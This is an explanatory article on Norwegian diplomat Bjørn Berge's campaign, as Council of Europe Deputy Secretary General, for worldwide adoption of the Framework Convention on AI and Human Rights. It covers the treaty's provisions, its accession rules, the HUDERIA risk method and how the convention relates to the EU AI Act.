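# Bjørn Berge's advocacy for worldwide adoption of the Council of Europe AI convention

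## Berge's office and the treaty he promoted

Bjørn Berge is a Norwegian diplomat who was Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe from March 2021 until the end of August 2026. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. While in office, Berge urged governments in Europe and beyond to join its Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. No earlier international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) had been legally binding. A framework convention sets general principles and duties and lets each country choose how to meet them.

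Berge entered the Norwegian foreign service in 1990. The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists postings in Kuala Lumpur, Vienna and Stockholm, two years in the prime minister's office, and a year running the campaign of Norway's candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. From 2009 he worked in Strasbourg, first as head of the Secretary General's private office and then, from 2017, as secretary to the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body. According to the Council of Europe's biography, he wrote speeches for three Norwegian foreign ministers. He has also published several books about speeches. The Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, elected him on 26 January 2021 by 185 votes to 112, as the Armenian news outlet Aravot (2021) reported. He stayed about six months beyond his five-year term. The Assembly chose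 the Dutch diplomat Tanja Gonggrijp to replace him in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and she took over on 1 September.

### What a deputy secretary general can do

The Deputy Secretary General helps the Secretary General manage the organisation and stands in when necessary. Berge's brief covered the budget, staff policy and internal reform. AI was one of many subjects he spoke about.

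Berge's office helps him promote the treaty mainly by giving him access to senior government officials. In October 2023 he went to Kyoto for the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. His schedule there included talks with Japan's State Minister of Justice and with vice-ministers for communications and foreign affairs, according to the Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General at IGF* (2023). Japan was already taking part in the treaty negotiations and signed in early 2025, but it is unknown whether the Kyoto meetings contributed to that. A deputy secretary general can also receive a government's signature on the organisation's behalf. Berge's official page at the Council of Europe lists such an appointment for 9 March 2026, when Ukraine's ambassador signed a different treaty, on the protection of lawyers.

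Berge could not commit any state to the convention, which gives the Deputy Secretary General no task of his own. Each signatory gives its own consent and deposits the document with the Secretary General (Council of Europe, 2024). The Committee of Ministers and the states already bound decide whether to invite other countries.

Berge's speeches are best read as the Council of Europe's position in his own words. He spoke of "our" convention, and colleagues also asked states to join. Hanne Juncher, a director at the organisation, ended a speech on 1 November 2024 by encouraging like-minded states, members or not, to do so. Juncher (2024) also set out much of the same case for a global legal framework in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Berge's examples are more his own. He began *Side-event “Legal certainty and trust in AI”*, a speech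 to parliamentarians in April 2025, with a Norwegian who typed his own name into ChatGPT and read, falsely, that he had killed his two sons.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is easy to confuse with the European Union, especially because one of the EU's institutions is called the Council of the European Union. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations, told an audience in Riyadh in December 2024 that the Council of Europe "has got nothing to do with the European Union", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). He compared it to a United Nations for Europe with no economic side, and said governments set it up after the Second World War to secure peace through human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

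The Council of Europe and the EU are separate institutions, though all 27 EU countries are among the Council's 46 members. The larger difference is in how they make law. The EU can pass regulations, such as its AI Act, that apply directly in every member state, while the Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only those that agree to them. All 46 members have agreed to its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which has a court in Strasbourg whose judgments bind them, but the AI convention has no such court. The EU negotiated the AI convention on behalf of its 27 members and can join it alongside individual countries.

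### What the convention contains

The convention's aim, set out in Article 1, is to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, are "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Article 2 defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

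The convention places duties on states. Most of its articles require each party, meaning each state or organisation bound by the treaty, to "adopt or maintain" measures for a given purpose. A country whose laws already meet a requirement can keep them without passing new ones. The convention is meant to ensure that existing human rights still apply when an AI system makes or informs a decision, and, as Juncher pointed out, it does not create new rights.

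Two general obligations come first. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations, and they must seek to protect democratic institutions and processes, including the independence of judges and people's ability to form opinions freely. Seven principles follow:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
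- accountability and responsibility for harm
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

The treaty's provisions differ in strength. Parties must adopt measures "to ensure" accountability. They need to act on reliability only "as appropriate", and for safe innovation they are only called on to allow supervised environments for testing new systems. The rules are also looser for private companies than for public authorities, and national security activities are largely exempt.

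Article 16, on risk, is the most detailed part of the convention. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should match the severity and probability of the possible harm and continue through the system's life, with monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they should also take account of the views of those whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after any significant modification. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention itself bans no uses of AI and leaves each party to judge which ones are incompatible with human rights.

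Suppose a welfare office rejects a claim on the advice of an AI system. Under the convention's provisions on remedies, the state should have ensured that the office documented the relevant information about the system, that the claimant can get enough of it to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. If she dealt with a chatbot along the way, the state should have sought to ensure, where the context called for it, that she knew it was one. But Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's international obligations, so how much the article adds depends a good deal on what a country has already promised elsewhere.

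Each party to the convention must set up or designate one or more independent bodies with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Internationally, the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, to which each must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help to settle disputes amicably, but the text gives it no power to fine a party or order it to change course. Berge (2025) said in *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, a speech in London, that the convention was designed to turn democratic values into "enforceable obligations". The convention does impose obligations, but enforcement rests almost wholly with the national bodies and courts of each party.

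### From Helsinki to Vilnius

The idea predates Berge's term. In *High Level Segment*, his remarks in Rome in April 2022, Berge traced it to a 2019 meeting in Helsinki, where member states' ministers agreed to look into standards for AI. A preparatory committee then studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, first met in Rome the same week as Berge's remarks. On 30 June 2022, the ministers' deputies instructed it to draft a binding treaty built on general principles and open to countries outside the organisation, according to the chronology in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that followed the talks closely.

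All 46 member states negotiated the treaty, together with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Most of them had no AI legislation. David Fairchild, who spoke for Canada at the Riyadh session, recalled in Digital Watch's transcript that there was "frankly no floor" from which to start, so the negotiators had to build one. He said they wanted to agree on what a cat looks like and leave its colour to each country, which is a fair description of a framework convention.

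Accounts differ on how open the process was. In Kyoto, Berge said in *Internet Governance Forum* that civil society and the private sector were among those leading and contributing to the work. Yet in January 2023 CAIDP had protested against a decision to exclude civil society organisations, including itself, from the drafting group. Both accounts are partly right. The Council of Europe says 68 representatives of civil society, academia, industry and other bodies took part in developing the treaty, but they were observers and did not take part in the most detailed work on the wording.

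The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text unanimously on 17 May 2024. Riondel (2024), co-secretary of the committee that drafted it, recorded the adoption in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The Council of Europe announced that the first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU.

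### Signature, ratification, accession and entry into force

None of those ten took on the treaty's duties that day. Signature is a state's formal statement that it supports a treaty and means to join. Ratification is the later act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved the treaty. The convention also mentions "acceptance" and "approval", which have the same effect as ratification. Accession lets a state join without signing first, but for this convention it becomes available only once the treaty is in force.

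The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, which is when it begins to bind its parties. At least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts once these conditions are met. If the last ratification needed arrived on 10 January, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. The same waiting period applies to parties that ratify later.

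Berge did not always distinguish between parties and signatories. In April 2025 he told parliamentarians that "15 Parties have signed", though in the treaty's terms these were signatories. In the same speech he asked his audience to help move ratification forward, which was necessary because the treaty did not yet bind any of the signatories.

### HUDERIA, the risk assessment method

Article 16 requires parties to manage risk but does not set out a procedure, so the Council of Europe produced an optional method, called HUDERIA, for assessing AI's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal.

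The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements. If the welfare office followed them, it would begin with a context-based risk analysis. Its staff would record the system's purpose, the data it uses and the people it may affect, and would look for risk factors in its setting, design and planned use. They would then estimate how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how probable it is. This analysis would determine how much further work the system needs, and might show that AI is the wrong tool. Next, the office would consult the people affected to check its view of the possible harms against theirs. It would then assess the risks and impacts more fully. Finally, it would plan how to reduce them and provide remedies, with repeated reviews as the system or its surroundings change. Users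 may reorder the elements or use only some of them.

HUDERIA has no legal force and is not an official aid to interpreting the convention. A party may use another method as long as it meets the treaty's requirements. The drafting committee adopted the methodology, which describes the process in general terms, on 28 November 2024. It adopted the first part of the model, which supplies the working materials, on 5 November 2025. In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, delivered in Seoul a month later, Berge presented the two together as a governance toolkit for governments and industry. The toolkit was still incomplete because the model's materials covered only the initial risk analysis.

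### Berge's speeches for the treaty

Berge's known speeches on the convention fall between April 2022 and December 2025, with a gap around its adoption and opening for signature. The Internet Governance Forum's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) listed him as keynote speaker for the Riyadh session of 15 December 2024, but the transcript has no remarks by him. In 2026 his official page showed speeches on environmental defenders and the European Convention on Human Rights, but none on AI. The published texts of his Seoul and London speeches are scripts marked "check against delivery", so his spoken words may have differed slightly.

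- 4 April 2022, Rome: at the drafting committee's first meeting, Berge called for a framework convention reaching beyond Europe.
- 8 October 2023, Kyoto: Berge asked governments at the Internet Governance Forum to join the talks and later sign.
- October 2023, Kyoto: he described the treaty under negotiation in the Council of Europe's *Opening statement by the DSG at the Opening Session for Stakeholders*.
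- 9 April 2025, Strasbourg: Berge asked parliamentarians to help with ratification.
- 2 December 2025, Seoul: Berge encouraged all states, including non-members, to sign and ratify.
- 15 December 2025, London: Berge repeated that appeal at a parliamentary conference on AI in Westminster.

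## What "open to the world" means

In Kyoto on 9 October 2023, Berge described the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime as "born in Europe" but "open to the world", according to the Council of Europe's text of the speech. He wanted the AI convention, which states were still negotiating, to spread in the same way. His argument, pieced together from several speeches, is that rules confined to one region will fall short because AI crosses borders. He also holds that states on several continents share enough values to accept one legal standard, and so should all join it.

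### The argument in Kyoto and Seoul

A day earlier, at a session on AI and human rights, Berge had said that technology was affecting every country and community, and that states needed to agree on solutions to the problems they shared. He listed the countries outside Europe that were already in the talks: Canada, the United States, Mexico, Israel and Japan, along with Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, which had joined that week. He said other "like-minded countries" still had time to join the talks or follow them as observers. He also said the treaty had "the potential for truly global reach", and appealed to the governments present to consider joining the process and later signing.

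On 9 October, Berge made shared values a condition of that invitation, welcoming others "where they share our objectives and values". In Seoul on 2 December 2025, the condition was less explicit. He referred to "global values" and encouraged "all states" to sign and ratify, because responsible AI had to be "a shared global project, not a regional luxury".

Regional rules can work even though AI crosses borders. Suppose the welfare office described earlier buys its AI system from a company on another continent. Its government can still tell the office how to test the system, what to record and how claimants can appeal. National or regional law falls short mainly when the person causing the harm is abroad. In Seoul, Berge mentioned deepfake videos aimed at politicians, including President Maia Sandu, in Moldova's parliamentary elections. When such videos come from another country, the convention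 helps only if that country has joined and acts against their makers. A government that sponsors such interference is unlikely to join.

A better reason for common rules is that they keep national laws from drifting apart. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, argues that countries need to coordinate, in part to avoid this fragmentation. The benefit grows with each country that takes part, so it supports a treaty among a few dozen states as well as a worldwide one.

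The claim about shared values is well supported, up to a point. At the Riyadh session in December 2024, Tetsushi Hirano, speaking for Japan, said that 57 states had agreed on the convention and that Japan shared the Council of Europe's core values, according to Digital Watch. The 57 are the organisation's 46 members and the 11 non-member states that negotiated alongside them. Their agreement shows that one text can suit legal systems in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Australia, but it is not evidence about the rest of the world. Two parts of Berge's argument are in tension here. If the problem is that AI crosses every border, the treaty needs every state to join, but a standard built on shared values can rely only on the states that hold them.

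It is unclear whether Berge took part in the Riyadh session. The Internet Governance Forum (2024) had announced that he would introduce it, but according to Digital Watch's record, the chair, Thomas Schneider, turned directly to Australia's ambassador after a few opening sentences. Software produced the record and attributed some remarks to the wrong speakers, so it cannot prove that Berge was absent. Still, there is no basis for attributing any of the session's arguments to him.

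### Training and technical standards

In Seoul, Berge said the Council of Europe's training in HUDERIA, its optional method for assessing AI risks, extended to partners in Asia, Africa and the Americas. Any state may use HUDERIA, whether or not it has signed the treaty, so the method is more widely available than the treaty, but the training was modest in scale. Hoxtell reports that a June 2025 session, the HUDERIA Academy, had about 100 participants from 30 countries, and that it was unclear whether there would be money for more.

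Berge also presented the convention as a bridge between human rights and technical standards. This suited his audience, because the summit's organisers were three standards bodies: ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), its electrical counterpart the IEC, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The Council of Europe put attendance at 300 senior figures from international bodies, civil society and universities. Berge told them that their work supplied the metrics and benchmarks needed to apply the convention's legal principles.

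A hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic system is reliable enough to use. The convention makes reliability a principle but sets no acceptable error rate. A technical standard can specify how to measure the error rate, and under HUDERIA the hospital would also ask which patients an error would harm and how badly. Companies often follow international standards in countries that may never join the treaty, so standards could be the most practical route to worldwide influence. They are also a weaker route, because a company's compliance with a standard gives patients no right to complain or to see the records, which is the sort of protection the convention asks states to provide.

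The Council of Europe's link with standards bodies depends more on working relations than on law. Schneider said in Riyadh that the Council of Europe was preparing HUDERIA's detailed materials in cooperation with ISO, the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The convention encourages its parties to cooperate with "relevant stakeholders" but gives standards bodies no formal role.

### Who may sign and who must wait

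In Riyadh, Nigel Casimir of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked how more countries could join the treaty, and whether it might be adjusted for them when they did. Schneider replied that any country that meets certain standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law could become part of the process. That was a fair summary of the policy, but the legal position is narrower.

Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) allows only three kinds of signatory: the organisation's member states, the EU, and non-member states that took part in drafting the text. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) names eleven such non-members. Seven are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Any of them may sign before or after the convention enters into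 force.

This made Berge's appeal in Kyoto more important than he explained, because only governments that joined the talks before they ended gained a lasting right to sign. The nine non-European participants he named are all on the final list, along with Australia and the Holy See. He may have omitted those two even though they were already taking part, so it is unclear whether his appeal persuaded any government to join. He also said the convention would be "open to signature from countries around the world", but the final text is more restrictive.

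All other countries must use accession, under Article 31. They cannot begin until the convention is in force, and then they need an invitation. A note by the Council of Europe's treaty office, dated January 2025, explains the procedure:

1. The country asks to join, normally in a letter from its foreign minister to the Secretary General.
2. The organisation's staff consult all 46 member states, including those that have not joined the convention, as well as any parties from outside the organisation.
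3. A group of diplomats who handle legal cooperation for the Committee of Ministers examines the request and passes it to the Committee.
4. The Committee decides whether to issue an invitation. This takes a two-thirds majority and the consent of every party to the convention.
5. The country has five years to accept by depositing its instrument of accession, the document in which it agrees to be bound.

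A single party can therefore keep a country out. Non-European countries such as Japan or Canada would also have this veto after ratifying. The parties can use it to enforce the condition about shared values that Berge mentioned in Kyoto. But Article 31 does not require a party to give reasons, so a government could also block a country over an unrelated dispute, and the number of possible vetoes rises as more countries join.

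Countries that join late have less say over the text. David Fairchild, who spoke for Canada in Riyadh, said that late joiners had to take the treaty as it was, which answered much of Casimir's second question. They would have some influence after joining, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. However, the Committee of Ministers must approve the amendment first, and non-member states have no vote there. Non-member states that join must also pay towards the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states bound by the treaty, while member states cover their share through the Council of Europe's ordinary budget.

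### Could South Korea have signed?

South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, opened the summit at which Berge encouraged all states to sign and ratify the convention. South Korea could not have done so that day, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe and did not take part in the negotiations, so Article 30 gives it no right to sign. It could not have acceded either, because the convention was not yet in force.

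South Korea cannot join this treaty by signing and ratifying it, because the chance to earn a right to sign ended with the negotiations. It would have to wait for the treaty to enter into force, ask for an invitation, get the consent of all the parties, deposit its instrument of accession and then wait the usual period. In the meantime, it could seek observer status in the Council of Europe's work on AI, which Hoxtell reports it had expressed interest in. That would let it follow discussions and build contacts, but not sign the treaty.

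In Seoul, Berge supported his claim of openness by naming four signatories from outside Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. All four had helped to negotiate the treaty, so they signed by the privileged route for negotiating states. According to Hoxtell's list, Israel was the only other non-member to have signed. That left six states outside the Council of Europe that could have signed immediately: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

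Other descriptions have also been imprecise. When Canada and Japan signed in Paris in February 2025, the Council of Europe correctly announced that countries from all over the world would become eligible to join after entry into force, but it didn't mention the invitation and the vote. Hoxtell calls the convention "universally open to accession", though it would be more accurate to call it open to applications from any state.

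### The two precedents

In Kyoto, Berge cited two older treaties as evidence that a Council of Europe convention can spread beyond Europe. The Budapest Convention deals with cybercrime and helps police obtain electronic evidence from other countries, and Convention 108 deals with data protection. He urged governments to join both.

The Budapest Convention opened for signature in November 2001. Berge said in October 2023 that 68 countries had joined. The Council of Europe has only 46 members, so at least 22 of those countries were non-members, or about one for each year since 2001. The total later reached 76, including at least 30 non-members. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists the accession of Papua New Guinea on 6 May 2026.

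Convention 108 has spread much more slowly. It opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. All 46 member states have ratified it, but only nine other countries have. One is Russia, which joined while it was still a member, and the other eight are outside Europe. The first of these, Uruguay, became a party in 2013.

| | Budapest Convention | Convention 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 1981 |
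| Parties outside the Council of Europe | at least 30 | 9, including Russia |
| Main subject | cybercrime and electronic evidence | protection of personal data |

The AI convention looks more like Convention 108 than the Budapest Convention in the benefits and duties of joining. Police forces have a direct interest in the Budapest Convention, because a country that joins can get help from the others with its own investigations. Allison Peters of the US State Department praised this cooperation in Riyadh and expected the AI convention's follow-up meetings to be useful in a similar way. Those meetings will let governments compare laws and share information about risks, but a new party will not gain anything as tangible as evidence for a criminal case, and most of its duties will be domestic.

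The AI convention made a faster start outside Europe than Convention 108. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay followed within about a year. Signatories may take years to ratify or never do so, but these signatures suggest that the AI convention need not wait three decades, as Convention 108 did, for its first party from outside Europe.

A treaty can also influence countries that never join it. Berge said that more than 100 countries had used the Budapest Convention as inspiration for their own laws, well above the number of parties. The AI convention could serve as a model in the same way, particularly where governments are writing their first rules on AI. But a country that only borrows from the convention does not have to report to the parties and can drop the borrowed rules at any time.

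Hoxtell, drawing on an interview with a civil society representative, writes that the cybercrime treaty's success also led states opposed to strict standards to press for a weaker alternative at the United Nations. If the AI convention spreads, its supporters may face a rival text too.

### How global is it?

Critics can fairly say that "global" overstates this treaty's reach. Hoxtell notes that China, India and Russia were absent from the negotiations and that few countries from the Global South took part, and finds that this left a "legitimacy gap". Five Latin American states took part, but no African ones did. Only Council of Europe members and states that negotiated the treaty may sign it, so China, India and every African country would have to ask for an invitation to join, which any existing party could block.

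Some negotiators did not want China to join. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, most of them involved in the talks, and found that US officials had seen the treaty partly as a tool in their contest with rivals such as China. They argued that it should cover national security uses of AI, partly because this would make it harder for governments with poor human rights records to join. They lost that argument because the EU would not accept it, but their position shows that at least one influential delegation valued the treaty partly for keeping some states out.

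The preamble to the Council of Europe's text has the same tension. It calls for a "globally applicable legal framework" and, a few paragraphs earlier, for cooperation with other states "that share the same values". The two phrases are compatible if "global" refers to principles that could work anywhere, but they are harder to reconcile with Berge's appeal in Seoul to all states.

China's absence from the convention changes very little for a welfare claimant in Norway, because her protection depends on what Norway does. It matters much more to Berge's case for worldwide adoption. If regional rules are inadequate because AI crosses borders, a treaty without some of the most important AI powers is inadequate for the same reason.

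The best reply is that a treaty can begin with some states and others can join later. Hoxtell doubts that the United Nations, with its much wider range of political systems, will produce meaningful AI regulation soon, whereas a group of largely like-minded states agreed on binding rules. By late 2025, Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had expressed interest in becoming observers. The convention also encourages its parties to help other states meet its terms and join, although under the explanatory report this help need not involve money.

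Hoxtell thinks the convention could in time match the reach of the Budapest Convention if enough states ratify it and it proves useful, but considers it unlikely to become the dominant global framework. Hoxtell warns in the study that without major players from outside Europe, the convention could become a European instrument with little legitimacy elsewhere. When GPPi reissued the study in March 2026, it said the treaty's value would depend partly on whether countries outside Europe ratified it.

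More countries can therefore join, but the precedents suggest that this will take decades. Countries such as Ghana and South Korea cannot accede until enough existing signatories have ratified the convention, so in the short run Berge's hopes for worldwide adoption depend on governments that have already signed.

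## The convention and the EU AI Act

The European Union was the first signatory to ratify the convention, and it intends to carry out its duties through the existing AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act applies directly to companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Berge did not mention it in his speeches for the treaty in Kyoto on 8 October 2023, or in Strasbourg, Seoul and London in 2025. In Kyoto, he said the Council of Europe coordinated with the EU, UNESCO and other bodies to keep its work "complementary and compatible" with theirs. In London, he cited the EU as one of the treaty's negotiators and signatories. He is not known to have compared the treaty with the Act in any speech or interview.

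Mario Hernández Ramos, who later chaired the Council of Europe's AI committee, called the convention and the EU AI Act "complementary" at a European internet governance meeting in June 2024, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3*.

### A treaty for states and a law for companies

The convention regulates what states do, while the AI Act directly regulates the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them, whether public or private. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, draws this distinction and traces the Act's design to product safety law. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, and backs its rules with fines. The convention has no risk classes, so each party must judge for itself how serious a risk is and how to respond.

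In EU countries, the AI Act classes a system that helps a welfare office decide claims as high-risk, so its supplier must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance, cybersecurity and monitoring. In a country bound only by the convention, the government must ensure that the office manages the system's risks, but the supplier's own duties depend on national law.

For now, the contrast is smaller in practice than in the texts, because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission (2025) noted in its proposal that the EU join the treaty, but most of its duties were to apply later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI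 Enters Into Force* (2026).

The two texts are legally compatible. They define an AI system in nearly the same way, and the convention's drafters took their wording from the OECD. Article 22 of the convention lets any party give more protection than the convention requires, so the Act's stricter rules can stand. Under Article 27, parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided they respect the convention's purpose and apply it fully in their dealings with other parties. The same applies to a party outside the EU, as Norway would be, to the extent that EU rules bind it.

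### What Article 3 asks of companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention in full to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report interprets "public authority" broadly, to include every level of government from national to municipal, as well as contractors that provide public services. The treaty therefore still applies when a welfare office pays a company to run its AI system.

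For all other private activity, such as a bank using AI to decide who gets a loan, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that suits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

Every party to the convention has a binding duty to address the risks that private companies create, so the common claim that the convention exempts them goes too far. The duty can be light, however. According to the explanatory report, a party need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish applying the treaty's principles to companies from taking other measures, since a state that chooses to apply the principles also has wide freedom in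 how it does so.

Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made declarations under Article 3 by mid-2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, without naming a law. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The EU chose the same option as Norway and said it will apply the treaty to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU by implementing the AI Act. It added that other EU laws may contribute.

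Once Norway and Ukraine are both bound by the treaty, it could therefore protect bank customers differently in each country. The declarations alone don't show how much the protection would differ, because neither country described its measures. The EU's declaration is the easiest to check, since anyone can read what the Act requires of a bank. Because of that declaration, postponing the Act's high-risk duties also delays part of what the EU has promised to do under the treaty. The delay is not an obvious breach, because existing EU laws on data protection and discrimination cover some of the gap and the convention sets no timetable for particular measures.

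### National security and defence

Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

The explanatory report limits the exemption further. If an intelligence agency and a police force use the same facial recognition system, the state may exempt the agency's national security work from the convention. The convention still covers ordinary police work, including investigations of threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. But it does not define national security, and it gives no international court the power to rule on whether a government has applied the term too broadly.

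The AI Act did much to shape the exemption. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had excluded only military uses in its 2021 proposal for the Act. Member states insisted on excluding national security as well, and then gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty negotiations. The United States had wanted the treaty to cover national security. Civil society groups, which feared that governments would use the exemption to hide abuses, won the wording on international law. That wording adds no new limit on spying, but it prevents a government from citing the convention as permission to ignore its other human rights obligations.

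### How the EU joined

The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) welcomed the vote as a sign of institutional support. National governments approved the treaty in the Council of the European Union on 21 April (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). This was the first of the five ratifications the treaty needs.

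Under the decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Ratification therefore brings no new AI law for people in the EU. Hoxtell found that EU officials had negotiated knowing that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty. Ratification does commit the EU to the other parties, so if it later repealed the Act, it would still need some measures that meet the treaty's principles and would have to report on them.

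In its decision, the Council of the European Union also found that the EU alone has the power to conclude the treaty, because the convention and EU law overlap so heavily, and that "only the Union should become a party". In London, Berge had encouraged all the Council of Europe's member states to sign and ratify. By the EU's reasoning, his appeal could apply only to the 19 members outside the EU, because the 27 EU members, including France and Germany, take part through the EU's own ratification.

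The EU will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If it fails, the Commission should make an exception and propose letting EU countries join individually as well. By mid-2026 the convention had 20 signatories besides the EU, so an EU with 27 votes could outvote all of them together. The parties must agree on the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block the EU's request.

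### Whose standard is it?

When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote on X that the European AI Act "goes global". De La Feld (2024), in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*, took this as a reference to the treaty's European footprint. Berge presented the convention as something a country could make its own, rather than as an extension of EU law, as von der Leyen had. In Seoul, where he called responsible AI a shared global project, he said the treaty's standards were "adaptable to national contexts".

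There is some evidence for her view. Hoxtell credits the Commission with bringing several of the Act's ideas into the treaty, including duties that rise with the level of risk, transparency for people who deal with AI, and supervised testing of new systems. But the treaty lacks the bans, the list of high-risk uses and the fines that give the Act its force. The drafters also drew on principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 group of large economies. The EU lost to the United States on how the treaty would treat private companies.

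Von der Leyen's description could also make Berge's task harder. A government that does not want to adopt EU regulation may hesitate over a treaty that the EU presents as its own law under another name. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell (2025) advises the EU to support the convention's expansion to avoid the impression of "a purely European project". The same paper describes a three-level model, with the convention's principles at the top, a risk method such as HUDERIA in the middle, and detailed law such as the AI Act below. Japan or Uruguay could use its own law at the lowest level, which is close to what Berge proposed in Seoul.

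### Did wide membership weaken the text?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and took part in the talks as part of the EU's delegation. In March, as the last round began, EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity" because its provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would apply them differently, undermining the legal certainty a common treaty is meant to provide. The EDPS also objected that the draft had no "red lines", or outright bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. It noted that the Council of Europe had set such a line before by banning human cloning in a protocol to its biomedicine convention.

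The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

Successive drafts support the critics. The first versions, published in 2022 and early 2023, applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision and access to the relevant records. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft dropped the direct rules for companies and most of these rights. That draft kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final treaty reduced it to a duty on states.

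It is harder to establish who was responsible because the negotiating records are confidential, but Hoxtell's interviews give a fairly clear answer on private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted companies excluded unless a state opted in, and its negotiators said they could not sign otherwise. The final text is closer to the American position, though the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare its approach.

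Like non-European states, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries favoured a looser text, putting wide membership ahead of ambition. This carried little risk for them because the AI Act would protect their own residents whatever the treaty said. A preparatory study in 2020 had already listed the advantages of a framework convention: more states would be willing to join, and it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could hold back innovation.

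Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the result as necessary for a treaty that would extend beyond one continent. "We must take into account other cultures and legal systems," he told Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, a report published before the final round. He argued that without the countries that have the largest AI industries, Europe would remain a "closed club". His critics replied that private companies pose the greatest danger, and more than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking negotiators to make the treaty cover them. Swissinfo noted that the committee's instructions required a global view of the subject, but not as many signatures as possible.

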